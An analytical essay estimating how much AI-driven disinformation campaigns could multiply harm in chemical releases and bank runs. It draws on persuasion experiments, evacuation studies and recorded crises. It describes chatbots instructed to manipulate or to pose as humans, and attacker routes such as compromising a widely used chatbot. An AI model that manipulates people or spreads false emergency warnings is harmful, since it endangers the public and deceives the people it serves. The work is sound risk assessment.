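# From AI persuasion experiments to public behaviour in a crisis: estimating a damage multiplier

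## What a damage multiplier is and which quantities it needs

A damage multiplier is the number by which an information campaign multiplies the harm from an attack or a disaster. If a chemical release would kill 100 people without such a campaign and 120 when someone spreads false warnings throughout the city, the multiplier is 1.2. Most of the evidence comes from persuasion experiments by political scientists and psychologists, in recent years with AI chatbots as the persuaders, and from studies by traffic engineers and disaster researchers of what people do in emergencies. An estimate of the multiplier needs both kinds of evidence, but few papers combine them.

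In October 2026 a storage tank in Toledo, Ohio, exploded and began to release glycidyl methacrylate, an irritant used in plastics and paints. City officials evacuated the 983 people within a mile and asked everyone within three miles to stay indoors, according to Geo News' *What chemical exploded in Ohio?* (2026). Some residents mistook thick fog for the chemical cloud. If thousands of the people told to stay indoors had acted on false messages telling them to drive out of the city at once, they would have left homes where they were fairly safe and filled the roads that evacuees needed.

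Nobody did this in Toledo, but similar false alarms do occur. *'Alien Attack' alert shocks thousands in Brazil* (Arora, 2026) reported that an intruder sent bogus alerts through Brazil's civil defence system, and that some people who read of a tornado looked for safer places inside their homes. *AI image of deadly snake sent Santa Ana into panic* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that police in Santa Ana, California, warned residents about a venomous snake because of an AI-generated photograph, and that some parents kept their children indoors. These are anecdotes, and an estimate would need a count rather than "some parents".

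### What a persuasion experiment measures

An attitude is what a person thinks of something, an intention is what they say they will do, and an action is what they do. The three are easy to confuse. In *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks*, Waniek, Raman and colleagues (2020) showed 3,301 people a text message about a road accident and asked how likely they were, from 0 to 10, to take another route. About 89 percent answered 6 or higher. These answers are stated intentions from people who had no journey to change, and the researchers warn that real responses may differ.

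The 89 percent is also a level, not an effect. To measure an effect, researchers need a control group, picked at random from the same pool, that does not get the persuasion. The laboratory effect is the difference between the two groups in percentage points. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had some participants talk with a chatbot that argued for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants, while the control group watched an unrelated video. Support for the policy was about 13 points higher in the chatbot group, or about 13 more supporters in every hundred people.

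Chen and colleagues note that such studies involve what they call forced exposure. Participants in their experiments had to sit through the material, and the researchers told them to pay careful attention to the video. A real campaign has to get people's attention before it can persuade them.

One study can measure all three outcomes. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, recorded people's beliefs on a scale from 0 to 100, then asked for a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or agreeing to see an adviser, and then asked them to give up part of a cash bonus. The control group read static cards instead of talking to the AI. On health topics, the AI reversed more beliefs than the cards did when it was instructed to manipulate, but there was no significant difference in commitments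 in principle or in money given up. The charities and supplements were fictitious, so even giving up money was a real action only in the participant's mind, though it is still much closer to an action than a survey answer is.

### From a laboratory effect to extra actions

The number of extra actions that a campaign causes is a product of five quantities:

A = N × r × d × f × s

N is the population that could take the harmful action. In the Toledo example, this is the people between one and three miles from the tank. Reach, r, is the share of them who encounter the message in the time that matters, which may be an hour or two. The laboratory effect on the action is d. The surviving share, f, is the fraction of that effect that remains outside the study. The social multiplier, s, is the total number of extra actions divided by the number the campaign caused directly.

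Chen and colleagues worked through most of this chain for political persuasion. They advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered users a dollar to talk to it. The advertisement reached 8,253 users, of whom 73 made at least two statements to the chatbot, so the effective reach was about 0.9 percent. At that rate, an audience of 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations. The 13-point effect fell to 5 points after about a month, and a 5-point effect would yield 57,000 votes from those conversations.

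That calculation rests on three assumptions. First, Chen and colleagues explicitly take f as 1 for the chatbot, although they found their paid survey participants more willing to engage than the people who came through the advertisement. Second, for the comparison with video advertisements, they asked twelve specialists how much of a survey effect survives in the real world. The median answer was 14 percent, but answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent, a sixtyfold disagreement about one term of the product. Third, the calculation has no term for people influencing one another, which amounts to setting s at 1.

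The remaining assumption concerns what the study measured. Its participants gave opinions on a policy, and the calculation counts each changed opinion as a vote. When a study has only an attitude effect, a, the effect on the action is

d = c × a

where c is the number of people who newly act for each person whose attitude changes. Chen and colleagues in effect set c at 1. In a crisis c will depend heavily on which belief the campaign changes. Someone who comes to believe that a poisonous cloud is an hour away has an obvious reason to leave. Someone who comes to believe that the mayor is incompetent may do nothing different that night. Nobody can read c off the attitude data, so a study has to measure it, and a large a with an unknown c puts no useful floor under d.

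An assessor who multiplies the effect of a long conversation by the reach of a text message can overestimate the damage, because a conversation may persuade more people per hundred but far fewer people will have one. Forwarding can be counted twice. In the survey by Waniek and colleagues, 55 percent of respondents rated their likelihood of passing the alert to friends at 6 or more. If reach already includes people who got the message from a friend, s should cover only those who act because they see or hear of others acting. The value of s can fall below 1 if the sight of a jammed road persuades people to stay at home.

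### From extra actions to harm

Some of the public will do the harmful thing without any campaign. This is the baseline reaction, B, and in a chemical accident it can be very large. In January 2005 a train crash in Graniteville, South Carolina, ruptured a chlorine tank car and killed nine people. Officials ordered everyone within a mile to leave. Mitchell, Edmonds and colleagues (2005) surveyed households in the area for *Evacuation Behavior in Response to the Graniteville, South Carolina, Chlorine Spill*. Of the respondents between one and two miles out, where no evacuation order applied, 59 percent had left anyway, which disaster researchers call shadow evacuation. In that ring, 54 percent of respondents said they had received a message to evacuate. Only about a fifth of the households sent usable answers, and those who fled may have been more likely to reply, so the true share who left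 could be lower.

The Graniteville baseline matters for the formula because a campaign can only move people who would otherwise have stayed. There, 59 percent left without a campaign, so a campaign could have moved at most 41 people in every hundred, and the most easily frightened had already gone. Confusion caused much of the evacuation. Residents did not know how far they lived from the crash, and some areas were told to stay and later to go. Mitchell, Cutter and Edmonds (2007), in *Improving Shadow Evacuation Management*, thought that more exact place names in the warnings might have reduced the number who left.

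Elsewhere B is mostly a guess. American nuclear plants plan for the evacuation of a ten-mile zone, and federal guidance suggests assuming that 20 percent of residents in the next five miles will also leave. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Emergency Preparedness* (2013) that nobody knew how people outside the ten-mile zone would respond in a radiological emergency, according to a passage quoted in Power Magazine.

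The harm function, h, relates the number of people who act to the resulting harm. The harm a campaign adds is therefore h(B + A) − h(B), the harm from everyone who acts minus the harm from those who would have acted anyway. The evidence suggests that h is not a straight line, and that an extra car can do more or less damage than the one before it.

Waniek and colleagues simulated a day of Chicago traffic under false accident alerts. Tripling the share of drivers who obeyed, from a quarter to three quarters, raised the number of rides delayed by an hour or more about 27-fold, from about 1,100 to about 29,300. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, reported a much smaller effect in a summary of its evacuation research. At Indian Point, the plant with the largest nearby population in the country, a shadow evacuation of 60 percent added at most about 40 minutes to an 11-hour evacuation. *The impact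 of shadow evacuation on evacuation time estimates*, a study of 48 American plants, similarly found that raising shadow evacuation from 20 to 60 percent lengthened the time to clear 90 percent of the zone by half an hour or more at only five plants.

The regulator's explanation is that shadow evacuees slow people leaving the danger zone only if they clog the routes near its edge, that there are more roads further out, and that fewer people leave as distance grows. The last point did not hold in Graniteville, where households at two miles were as likely to leave as households at one, though both distances are short compared with the ten miles the regulator had in mind. The Chicago and Indian Point results are compatible if h stays nearly flat while the roads have room and rises steeply once they are full. A city's position on this curve depends on B, so a poor estimate of the baseline also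 spoils the estimate of the campaign's effect.

None of these studies measured deaths. A forty-minute delay may matter little to people with eleven hours to get out but a great deal to people downwind of a chlorine leak. Mitchell and colleagues wrote in 2005 that congestion may keep people who are truly threatened from leaving, and *Megaregion Disasters* (2019) gives longer clearance times as a reason to plan for shadow evacuation. Estimating casualties from a delay also requires a model of how the gas cloud moves.

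The harmful action can also be staying put. In May 2026 an evacuation order covered about 40,000 people near a leaking chemical tank in Garden Grove, California, and several thousand refused to leave, according to ARY News' *Thousands ordered to evacuate around leaking California chemical tank* (2026). An estimate for a campaign that told people to ignore such an order would need its own N, B and h.

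Let H be the harm of the event with the ordinary public reaction, that is, the physical harm plus h(B). The damage multiplier is

M = 1 + [h(B + A) − h(B)] / H

Because H is the denominator, M depends on the size of the event as much as on the power of the campaign. If a campaign causes 20 extra deaths, M is 3 when the event alone would have killed 10 people and 1.02 when it would have killed 1,000. We therefore can't assume that an M from a small accident applies to a catastrophe.

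### Three ratios that look alike

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chemical release kills 100 people when there is no campaign. The chemical kills 80, and the other 20 die because of how the public reacted, in crashes and on blocked roads. A campaign run with AI raises the total to 120. One run by people without AI would have raised it to 115.

| Question | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
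| How does harm from public reaction compare with physical harm? | 20 against 80 | 0.25 |
| How much worse does the campaign make the event? | 120 against 100 | M = 1.2 |
| How much worse is the AI-run campaign than the human-run one? | 120 against 115 | about 1.04 |

Reports that panic hurt more people than the gas did concern the top row. They can't be used to estimate M, because the panic may have happened without any campaign. Reports that a chatbot persuades as well as a person are relevant to only part of the bottom row. In the example, AI's added share is 5 of the 20 added deaths, the ones a campaign without AI would not have caused. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference in the attitude effect, a, between their chatbot and a video of a human advocate, and they did not measure d. Even if d is the same for both, AI can still have an added share through r, because a machine can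 write more messages in the first hour than a staff of people could.

Anyone assessing an attack combined with an information campaign needs M, because considering the physical attack alone would understate the expected casualties if M is well above 1. Emergency planners need the parts of M needed to estimate how many cars to expect. Those who assess AI models also need the share that AI adds, and they have a legal reason to consider harm as well as opinions. Akbulut and colleagues explain that the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative AI practices only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Their own experiment covers one-to-one conversations, causes no real harm (which would be unethical), and leaves out the use of AI to produce campaign material.

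There are three views on whether we can estimate M from experiments like these. The first is that effects measured in the laboratory shrink so much outside it that M will usually stay close to 1. The second is that fear, haste and imitation can turn a small effect into a large one during a crisis. The third is that an estimate should start from what the public did in past crises and use the experiments at most to adjust it.

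## The view that laboratory effects shrink in the world

People who hold the first view expect M to stay close to 1 because they expect A, the number of extra actions, to be small. Their case depends mostly on reach, r, and the surviving share, f. In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller described persuasion as two steps, in which a person must receive a message before accepting it. Forced exposure ensures the first step. Chen and colleagues tested both steps with similar chatbots, so their study helps show how much the first step can reduce the effect.

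### What paid participants did

Their two experiments had 10,417 participants in total, all from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. In the first, in December 2024, one group watched a three-minute video in which a teacher described undocumented students who excelled at school but could not afford college. Two other groups chatted by text with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from Anthropic, which posed as a fellow participant in one group and identified itself as an AI in the other. The researchers based its instructions on the training materials of earlier canvassing experiments, telling it to ask questions, show that it was listening, and keep each reply under 60 words.

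The chatbot moved people by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, averaged over three immigration questions, and the video moved them by 0.35. Having the chatbot pose as a human made no measurable difference. Among the two thirds of participants who answered a second survey five weeks later, a little over half of each effect remained.

Chen and colleagues use rough figures in their cost calculation, a fall from 13 percentage points to 5. Their example is the tuition question, but in the appendix the fall for that question is from 15.5 points to 6.9, and 13 and 5 are closer to the average of all three questions. Using 6.9 would make every cost given below more than a quarter lower, for both adverts and chatbots.

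The second experiment, in March 2025, replaced the long video with campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds and used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The chatbot scored 20.3 points against the advert's 19.1 on college tuition, 12.5 against 9.7 on the minimum wage, and 6.0 against 9.8 on which toilets transgender people may use. Averaged over the three topics, the share of people persuaded did not differ. This result alone does not show that a chatbot able to hold a million conversations at once could match a very large advertising campaign.

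### Finding an audience

Chen and colleagues then used adverts on Meta's platforms to recruit people to talk to the chatbot. The first set, which only invited people to chat, reached 14,523 accounts and produced 650 clicks, and 55 people typed at least one statement. The second set, which offered a dollar and gave the 0.9 percent reach, got 102 people to type something. In 59 percent of the conversations that started, the user typed nothing and so saw only the chatbot's greeting, which contained no argument.

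At the paid rate, an advert shown to 100,000 people would start about 880 real conversations. If each worked as well as it did on Prolific, about 115 people would change their minds, and only some of those would act. Even these numbers may be too high. Chen and colleagues point out that a university placed the adverts, and people respond to universities more readily than to other senders. The paid adverts also ran for two days, whereas a campaign during a chemical release might have an hour or two. If an attacker has to win each listener through an advert, emptying a town this way would be very slow.

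The low rate depends on people having to start talking to an unfamiliar chatbot. The main chatbots already had an estimated 121 million daily users in March 2025, and many of those people would presumably ask the one they normally use what to do if a tank exploded nearby. For a chatbot that people already use, r could be far higher than 0.9 percent. An attacker would first have to get control of it or feed it false information, and Chen and colleagues did not test either approach. They also did not test flooding social media with AI-written posts, which needs no conversation and which they say may be more cost-effective.

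### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues combined the two steps into a cost per persuaded voter. For the video advert, they assumed that a thousand views cost $50 and that only 1 percent of the 5-point effect survives in the field. That is one persuaded viewer in 2,000, at a cost of $100. For the chatbot, they assumed that the whole 5-point effect survives, which is one persuaded person in 20. A conversation cost $3.68 through the unpaid adverts, $2.64 through the paid ones and $2.39 on Prolific, so a persuaded voter cost between $48 and $74.

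On these figures chatbots are cheaper than adverts, but the comparison counts only 1 percent of one effect and all of the other. The 1 percent is the lowest answer any of the twelve specialists gave. Chen and colleagues chose it deliberately because field effects are often minimal and experts tend to overrate persuasion. The table keeps their prices and changes only this percentage. All rows but the first are simple arithmetic.

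| Surviving share assumed | Video advert | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for adverts, 100% for chatbots (Chen and colleagues) | $100 | $48–74 |
| 14% for both (the specialists' median) | about $7 | about $340–530 |
| 1% for both | $100 | $4,800–7,400 |
| 14% for adverts, 50% for chatbots | about $7 | about $95–150 |

The ranking reverses if chatbots and adverts are treated the same way. They persuaded equally well in the experiments, so they then differ only in price, and a conversation costs 48 to 74 times as much as an advert view. The chatbot costs less per persuaded voter only if adverts keep less than about 2 percent of their effect and the higher of two advert prices is used. In Google's own data, a thousand views cost $2.70 to $8.10. At that price, adverts cost $5 to $16 per persuaded voter even if only 1 percent of their effect survives.

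The specialists' 14 percent probably doesn't quite apply to a chatbot. They were asked about a YouTube advert that viewers can't skip but can easily ignore. Someone who has typed two replies to a chatbot is paying at least some attention, and the inattentive people have already dropped out of the count, so applying the 14 percent would discount for them twice. The last row therefore lets the chatbot keep half its effect, and it still costs well over ten times as much. The specialists were also asked about the effect one day after viewing. Chen and colleagues applied their answer to the five-week figure, which assumes that a field effect fades at the same pace as a survey effect.

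The cost per voter is a fair guide to how hard people are to reach, though an attacker may not care about the money. On this evidence, broadcast messages are a much bigger worry than persuasive conversations. This also matters for estimating how much AI adds, since people could send broadcasts long before chatbots existed.

Better models could change this. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two more survey experiments with 19,145 participants and reported that chatbots now beat adverts, by 20.3 points to 13.5 on college tuition and 13.6 to 5.9 on the minimum wage. They conclude that gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive, but their numbers support this only weakly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already scored 20.3 on tuition and 12.5 on the minimum wage in March 2025. The gap on tuition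 widened because the advert's score fell from 19.1 to 13.5. The advert's 5.9 on the minimum wage is the earlier score of 9.7, reweighted to match the new sample after a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the advert. Even if the new gap is real, persuading one and a half to two and a half times as many people per exposure does not make up for a price 48 to 74 times higher.

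### Campaigns on real doorsteps

Political scientists doubted survey effects before chatbots existed, and the main reason is a large set of field experiments, in which a campaign contacts some real voters at random and researchers compare them with the rest. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 such studies and added nine of their own. When campaigns contacted people within two months of a general election, the average effect on the choice of candidate was 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800, and zero was well within the margin of error. The most optimistic reading they would allow was one in 175. (Joshua Kalla is also an author of both chatbot papers, so these are not three independent teams.)

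Unread campaign mail is unlikely to be the full explanation. In the nine new studies, canvassers from a national organisation spoke to voters face to face, so the voters certainly received the message, and the average effect was still zero. Kalla and Broockman argue that by the end of a campaign voters have already heard everything they care to retain, from both sides, and that a party label decides the vote for most of them.

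Their exceptions fit this explanation. In ballot measures, where voters decide on a policy and the ballot shows no party, campaign contact moved about 3.2 percent of voters. Contact many months before a general election moved around 2 percent when researchers measured the effect immediately, though that estimate was less certain. The few studies that measured again later found the effect gone. Rival campaigns cancelling each other out can't explain the zeros, because researchers picked the contacted voters at random and an opponent would not have known whom to answer.

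These results suggest that f depends a great deal on whether people already have a settled answer and whether someone else is telling them the opposite. The three adverts in Chen and colleagues' second experiment averaged about 13 points. The general election result of 0.13 points is 1 percent of that, the same share that Chen and colleagues assumed for adverts, while the ballot measure result of 3.2 points is about a quarter. The comparison is loose because the topics, years and outcomes all differ.

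### Nudges at scale

Voting is an unusual decision, so evidence on other actions is useful. A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented, such as a reminder or a simpler letter, that leaves people free to ignore it. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) uses the records of two American "nudge units", teams that run nudge trials for government agencies. It compares 126 of their trials, covering more than 23 million people, with 26 trials from academic journals. On average, the published nudges raised the share of people who did the desired thing by 8.7 percentage points, while the nudge units' raised it by 1.4.

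This result is popular with people who think effects shrink, and *Scaling Nudges* (2025) cites it as evidence of smaller-than-anticipated impacts at scale. Most of the gap between the published trials and the nudge units has nothing to do with scale, though taken at face value the result gives an f of 16 percent, close to the specialists' 14. The typical published trial had 484 people in each group, against about 10,000 in the nudge units, and a small trial detects an effect only if the effect is large or chance inflates the estimate. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that researchers wrote up and published a trial with no significant result only about one time in ten. In the later journal version, they attributed about 70 percent of the gap to this selective publication and most of the rest to differences between the nudges, such as letters in place of personal contact.

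If we take away the 70 percent, the published effect falls to about 3.6 points and f rises to about 0.4. This higher value of f is more useful for AI persuasion because Chen and colleagues registered their plans in advance and had more than 700 people in every group, so chance inflates their results less. Cutting those results by five sixths, based on the nudge literature, would correct for inflation they mostly don't have.

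DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to forecast the results. The median forecast for the nudge units was 4 points, nearly three times the actual effect, while people who ran nudges professionally forecast 1.95. This lends some support to Chen and colleagues' decision to distrust their specialists' median, and to asking people with field experience when no field data exist.

### Fears about generative AI

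Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, applied similar reasoning to false stories made with AI. They argued that false stories were already cheap to produce and free to read, yet the average internet user consumes very little of them, and a small group of very active users consumes most. AI increases the supply of false stories, but not the time people have to read them or the number of people who want them. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets, so they would never see the better fakes. The bottleneck is reaching people, which cheaper writing doesn't make easier, so AI barely changes r in the formula.

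Two of the three, Simon and Altay (2025), restated the case in *Don't Panic (Yet)* after the elections of 2023 and 2024, in which nearly half the world's population could vote. They wrote that the predicted wave of decisive AI fakes did not come. They cite an eight-month advertising campaign aimed at 2 million persuadable voters, which changed turnout only slightly. They also cite an experiment that removed political adverts from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 American election and found no effect on turnout, political knowledge or opinions of the candidates. Commercial advertising does little better, since a company that spends 1 percent more on it typically sells about 0.1 percent more.

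The calm elections are the weakest evidence for this view. An effect of half a point would be invisible in a national result, so a normal-looking election can't rule one out. The advertising experiments are much better evidence, though they tested adverts, not conversations. Simon, Altay and Mercier also warn that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with strong news media, and that effects elsewhere might be larger.

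The theory itself has a more important limit. Simon and Altay say that mass persuasion mostly fails when it goes against people's incentives, preferences or values, which is why it is hard to get a smoker to quit or a loyal Democrat to vote Republican. People already want to survive, so to get them to drive away from a cloud of poison gas, a message only has to convince them that the gas is coming. By this account, a false evacuation warning should be among the easier messages to get people to believe.

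### From elections to emergencies

All of this evidence comes from elections, shops and government letters, where people have weeks to decide and usually know what they think. A frightened resident has little time and no settled opinion about where a gas cloud is heading. Kalla and Broockman's explanation strengthens this objection, because they found persuasion where party labels were missing or rival messages had not yet arrived. Both conditions hold in the first half hour after an explosion. The supply and demand argument is also weaker here. Simon, Altay and Mercier doubt that many people are looking for false stories they can't already find, but after an explosion people across the city are looking for information that does not exist yet.

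Defenders of the first view can reply that a crisis also brings more competing messages than any election. A false message has to compete with sirens, phone alerts, the news, and conversations with police officers and neighbours. Kalla and Broockman's theory predicts that persuasion fades as soon as people hear the other side. Some evidence suggests that people look for it. Simon, Altay and Mercier cite a study that, according to its title, found that people turned to trustworthy news outlets during the 2020 coronavirus pandemic.

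The reply is good when the competing messages are clear and arrive in time. In Graniteville they were confusing and probably led more people to flee. Timing may matter even more. In the election studies, early persuasion had months to fade before anyone voted, but a driver already in the queue out of town can't undo the jam by reading a correction. So the reply works better for an epidemic, where officials have weeks to answer a rumour, than for a chlorine leak, where the roads may fill before anyone denies it.

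## The view that a crisis can multiply small effects

People who expect M to be well above 1 can accept most of the case for shrinking effects, including that a campaign reaches few people, persuades only some of them, and so causes a small number of extra actions, A. They dispute that a small A means little harm, because in a crisis the extra people join many others who are already acting, on roads or in banks that may be close to their limits. In the formula, they expect a large social multiplier, s, and a steep harm function, h.

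### Why a few percent might be enough

RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, calls the uncertain period just after a disaster an information vacuum and warns that facts, rumours and fabrications quickly fill it. People who are already searching for news can find a false message without seeing an advert, and one posted in the first ten minutes may be the only specific answer they find.

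*AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) cites research suggesting that tools that attach corrections to posts, such as X's Community Notes, reduce the sharing of misinformation. It adds that "'eventually right' is functionally wrong" in an emergency.

Many people may also be close to acting before any false message arrives. Suppose everyone in a town has a level of alarm between 0 and 100 and drives away once it passes 70, and that a false message adds two points. On an ordinary day almost nobody is between 68 and 70, so almost nobody leaves. If a siren has spread a quarter of the town evenly between 60 and 70, the same message makes 5 percent of the town leave. The message is no more persuasive, but more people are near the threshold. An experiment on calm volunteers would miss this larger effect even if it measured the two points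 perfectly.

The siren alone will also have made some people act, and a campaign can't prompt them to act a second time. The argument is strongest when an event has alarmed many people but has not yet made them act.

Bank failures offer some support for this view. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reports that negative social media posts came before the first run on Credit Suisse, the Swiss bank that collapsed in 2023, and that spikes in internet searches matched what depositors did. Shares fell further at banks that people discussed more online. But large international banks outside the trouble did not show these patterns, which suggests that online talk mainly moves people who already have a reason to worry. The talk before the second Credit Suisse run was also about a real event, a main shareholder's decision not to put in more money, so the episode is weak evidence of what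 an invented story could do to a healthy bank.

The last part of the argument is about capacity. Suppose the roads out of a town can carry 4,000 cars before a gas cloud arrives, and 3,900 of its 10,000 households leave without any campaign. A campaign that persuades 50 more households to leave does no harm. One that persuades 300 more, or 3 percent of the town, leaves 200 cars in the queue when the cloud arrives. Neighbours who see the cars going may follow and lengthen the queue. Banks have a similar limit. The IMF's *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024) explains that a bank keeps only a fraction of its deposits ready to pay out. It can borrow or sell assets to cover slow withdrawals, but fast withdrawals can make it fail.

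The same 300 households would make no difference in a town where only 2,000 left on their own. An extra few percent is therefore dangerous when a town or a bank is already within a few percent of its limit, and anyone who predicts a large M has to show that the town or bank is that close. Indian Point's roads, for example, seem to have had more spare capacity than that.

Published versions of the view tend not to estimate how much a crisis multiplies small effects. *Reframing misinformation as informational-systemic risk in the age of societal volatility* argues that when a bank run or a pandemic spirals out of control, "the spark is often informational". Its banking example makes a weaker claim, only that online rumours helped speed up the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. York University's *AI-generated misinformation can create confusion and hinder responses during emergencies*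 (2025) warns that false information can lead to both unnecessary and delayed evacuations. Both arguments are plausible, but neither source gives a number.

### From 500 survey answers to a million pounds

The clearest attempt at a numerical estimate is a British study from February 2025 by Say No to Disinfo, a research company, and Fenimore Harper, a communications firm. They used AI to write fake articles about the possible collapse of large British banks, in the style of trusted news outlets, along with social media posts to spread them. According to Deepfake Watch's *As Risks Mount, Disunity Marks Global AI Summit*, they showed this material to a random sample of 500 people, then asked them whether they would move their money to another bank and whether they would share the information.

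Tech Monitor, a technology news site, gives most of the calculation that followed.

| Step | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People who say they are likely to move money | 33.6% "extremely" + 27.2% "somewhat" | 60.8% |
| Movers per 1,000 adverts | Not explained | 405 |
| Money they would move | 405 × £8,267, the average balance | about £3.3m |
| Money moved once people share the story | Not explained | up to £10.7m |
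| Money moved per £10 of adverts | Not explained | up to £1m |

Going from 60.8 percent to 405 people means discounting by about a third, presumably to allow for people who say they would move their money but would not. Several rules give about this result. Counting 80 percent of the "extremely likely" answers and half of the "somewhat likely" ones gives 404.8, counting two thirds of both groups gives 405.3, and counting all of the first group and a quarter of the second gives 404. The arithmetic alone can't show which rule the firms used, or whether they based it on records of what real depositors did.

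The sharing figure is easier to reconstruct. Deepfake Watch reports that 60 percent of respondents would tell one to three people and 20 percent would tell more than three. If the first group told two people each and the second told five, 1,000 viewers would pass the story to 2,200 more. If all 3,200 people moved money at the same rate, they would shift £10.7 million, which is the published figure. If this is what the firms did, they assumed that people who hear the story from a friend react as strongly as people shown the whole package in a survey, and that none of them had already seen it.

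The last step does not follow from the others. Deepfake Watch puts the cost of showing an advert to 1,000 people at less than £10, so £10 should move at least £3.3 million, rather than £1 million. The Cyprus Mail's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025), which carries a Reuters report, says the estimate also used figures for how many people would see the adverts. The numbers would agree if only about three in ten adverts counted as seen. Fabbri, in *AI Misinformation Could Lead To Mass Bank Withdrawals*, gives a cost of $90 to $150 for moving £150 million, or £12 million to £21 million per £10. Press accounts of the study's main result therefore differ by a factor of up to about twenty.

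The two firms claim less than some of the headlines suggest. They say that AI makes disinformation cheaper, quicker and more effective, that the risk to banks is growing, and that banks often overlook it. They advise banks to monitor social media alongside withdrawals. They calculate what a campaign "could" do and do not claim to have observed any withdrawals. The OECD's *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classes the study as a hazard because no such bank run has happened. The head of financial crime at Revolut, an online bank, told Reuters that an industry-wide event of this kind was unlikely but possible.

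### What happens when the assumptions change

The most basic problem is the missing baseline. Tech Monitor, the Cyprus Mail and Deepfake Watch mention no control group, so the 60.8 percent, like the 89 percent in the survey by Waniek and colleagues, is a level and not an effect. Some people are thinking of switching banks in any month, and asking about moving money straight after an article about a collapse encourages people to say yes. If a quarter of a control group had given the same answers after reading a neutral article, the effect would be about 36 points instead of 61.

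The calculation also counts everyone who says they would move their money as having transferred their whole balance. The firms point out that mobile banking lets people move money in seconds, which is a good reason to expect a smaller gap between what people say and what they do here than in an evacuation. But someone without a second account has to open one first, and many people would leave enough behind to pay the rent.

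The survey also showed the material to every participant, whereas in the field a person has to notice an advert and usually click on it. The first adverts run by Chen and colleagues drew clicks equal to about 4.5 percent of the accounts reached. At that rate, 1,000 adverts would bring 45 readers, 18 of whom would move about £150,000 in total. Those adverts invited people to chat with an AI, so a headline about someone's own bank might draw more clicks, and some people would react to the headline alone.

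Even £150,000 is an enormous return on £10, which may make the conclusion look safe. The trouble is that it can't keep growing in a straight line. Take an invented bank with £10 billion in deposits and customers who hold the average balance, so that it has about 1.2 million of them. An attacker could show each customer the advert once for about £12,000. Some 54,000 would click, about 22,000 would move their money, and the bank would lose about £180 million, or 1.8 percent of its deposits. More adverts would mostly reach the same customers again. (With the study's own figure of 405 movers per 1,000 adverts, the loss would be 40 percent.)

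A bank can probably find £180 million if it has a few days, so whether 1.8 percent is fatal depends on how many other customers follow. The study has no term for this. Its sharing step spreads the story to more readers, but in the calculation nobody withdraws money because other people are withdrawing theirs. The study assumes a very large direct effect and no imitation, although people often cite it as an example of a small effect that grows. We therefore can't use it to estimate s, which is the quantity that people who expect a large M need most.

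The survey also left out any reply from the bank. A real bank would deny the story, and the regulator and the newspapers would probably deny it too. *Bank Run, Interrupted*, a paper in *Management Science*, simulates a run that includes both the bank's replies and depositors copying one another. Its author used a language model to simulate depositors with the characteristics of a representative population, showed them a viral post meant to cause panic, and varied the bank's replies at random. The author then put the resulting withdrawal rates into a model in which withdrawals spread through a network of depositors. The author checked the simulated answers against human ones, but even a good match with survey answers would not show what people do with their savings.

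The bank-run study also can't measure how much AI added to the effect, because all its material came from AI and the coverage mentions no comparison group that read a fake article written by a person. Its only evidence on AI is about speed and cost, since the firms generated 1,000 posts in under a minute.

### Fifteen crises with AI-made falsehoods

Real crises should be a better test than survey answers. *Adding Fuel to the Fire* (2026) collects recent cases in which AI played some part. Sam Stockwell, Ardi Janjeva and Broderick McDonald wrote it for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. They counted at least 15 major crises with AI-driven information threats between July 2024 and December 2025, according to Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*.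 The threats included deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound), networks of automated accounts, and attempts to corrupt the data that AI models learn from.

The earliest of these cases drew the most visible public reaction. In July 2024 an attacker murdered three girls in Southport, in north-west England, and days of riots followed in several towns. A parliamentary inquiry said the lack of official facts about the suspect had allowed misinformation to grow. *Riot Starter* (Stockwell, 2026) traces the false information about the suspect to Channel3Now, a news site that apparently ran on AI with little human checking. Other people used AI to make songs that called on listeners to "hunt down" groups they linked to the attacker.

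People were hurt in the riots, but the evidence does not show how many rioters saw the AI material, or how many would have stayed at home without it. People can invent false names just as easily without AI. News Sniffer's *Community leaders can help curb false claims online after attacks in UK* reports that an anti-immigrant account called Europe Invasion also spread the claim that the suspect was a Muslim immigrant. Researchers say that platform algorithms and influential politicians amplified such rumours. Southport is decent evidence that false information can contribute to violence in an information vacuum, but it is poor evidence for any particular estimate of how much AI added.

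A second case allows a rough comparison. In May 2025 a man drove a car into the crowd at Liverpool FC's victory parade. Stockwell reports that inauthentic accounts, apparently seeking advertising revenue, posted 40 percent of the speculation that the driver was an immigrant or asylum seeker. This time the police quickly announced that the suspect was a white British man, and CETaS concluded that the statement helped prevent unrest. That supports the argument that an early official answer can stop a rumour from multiplying. Two cases can't settle the question, though, because the crimes differed and the Liverpool rumour was unusually easy to refute.

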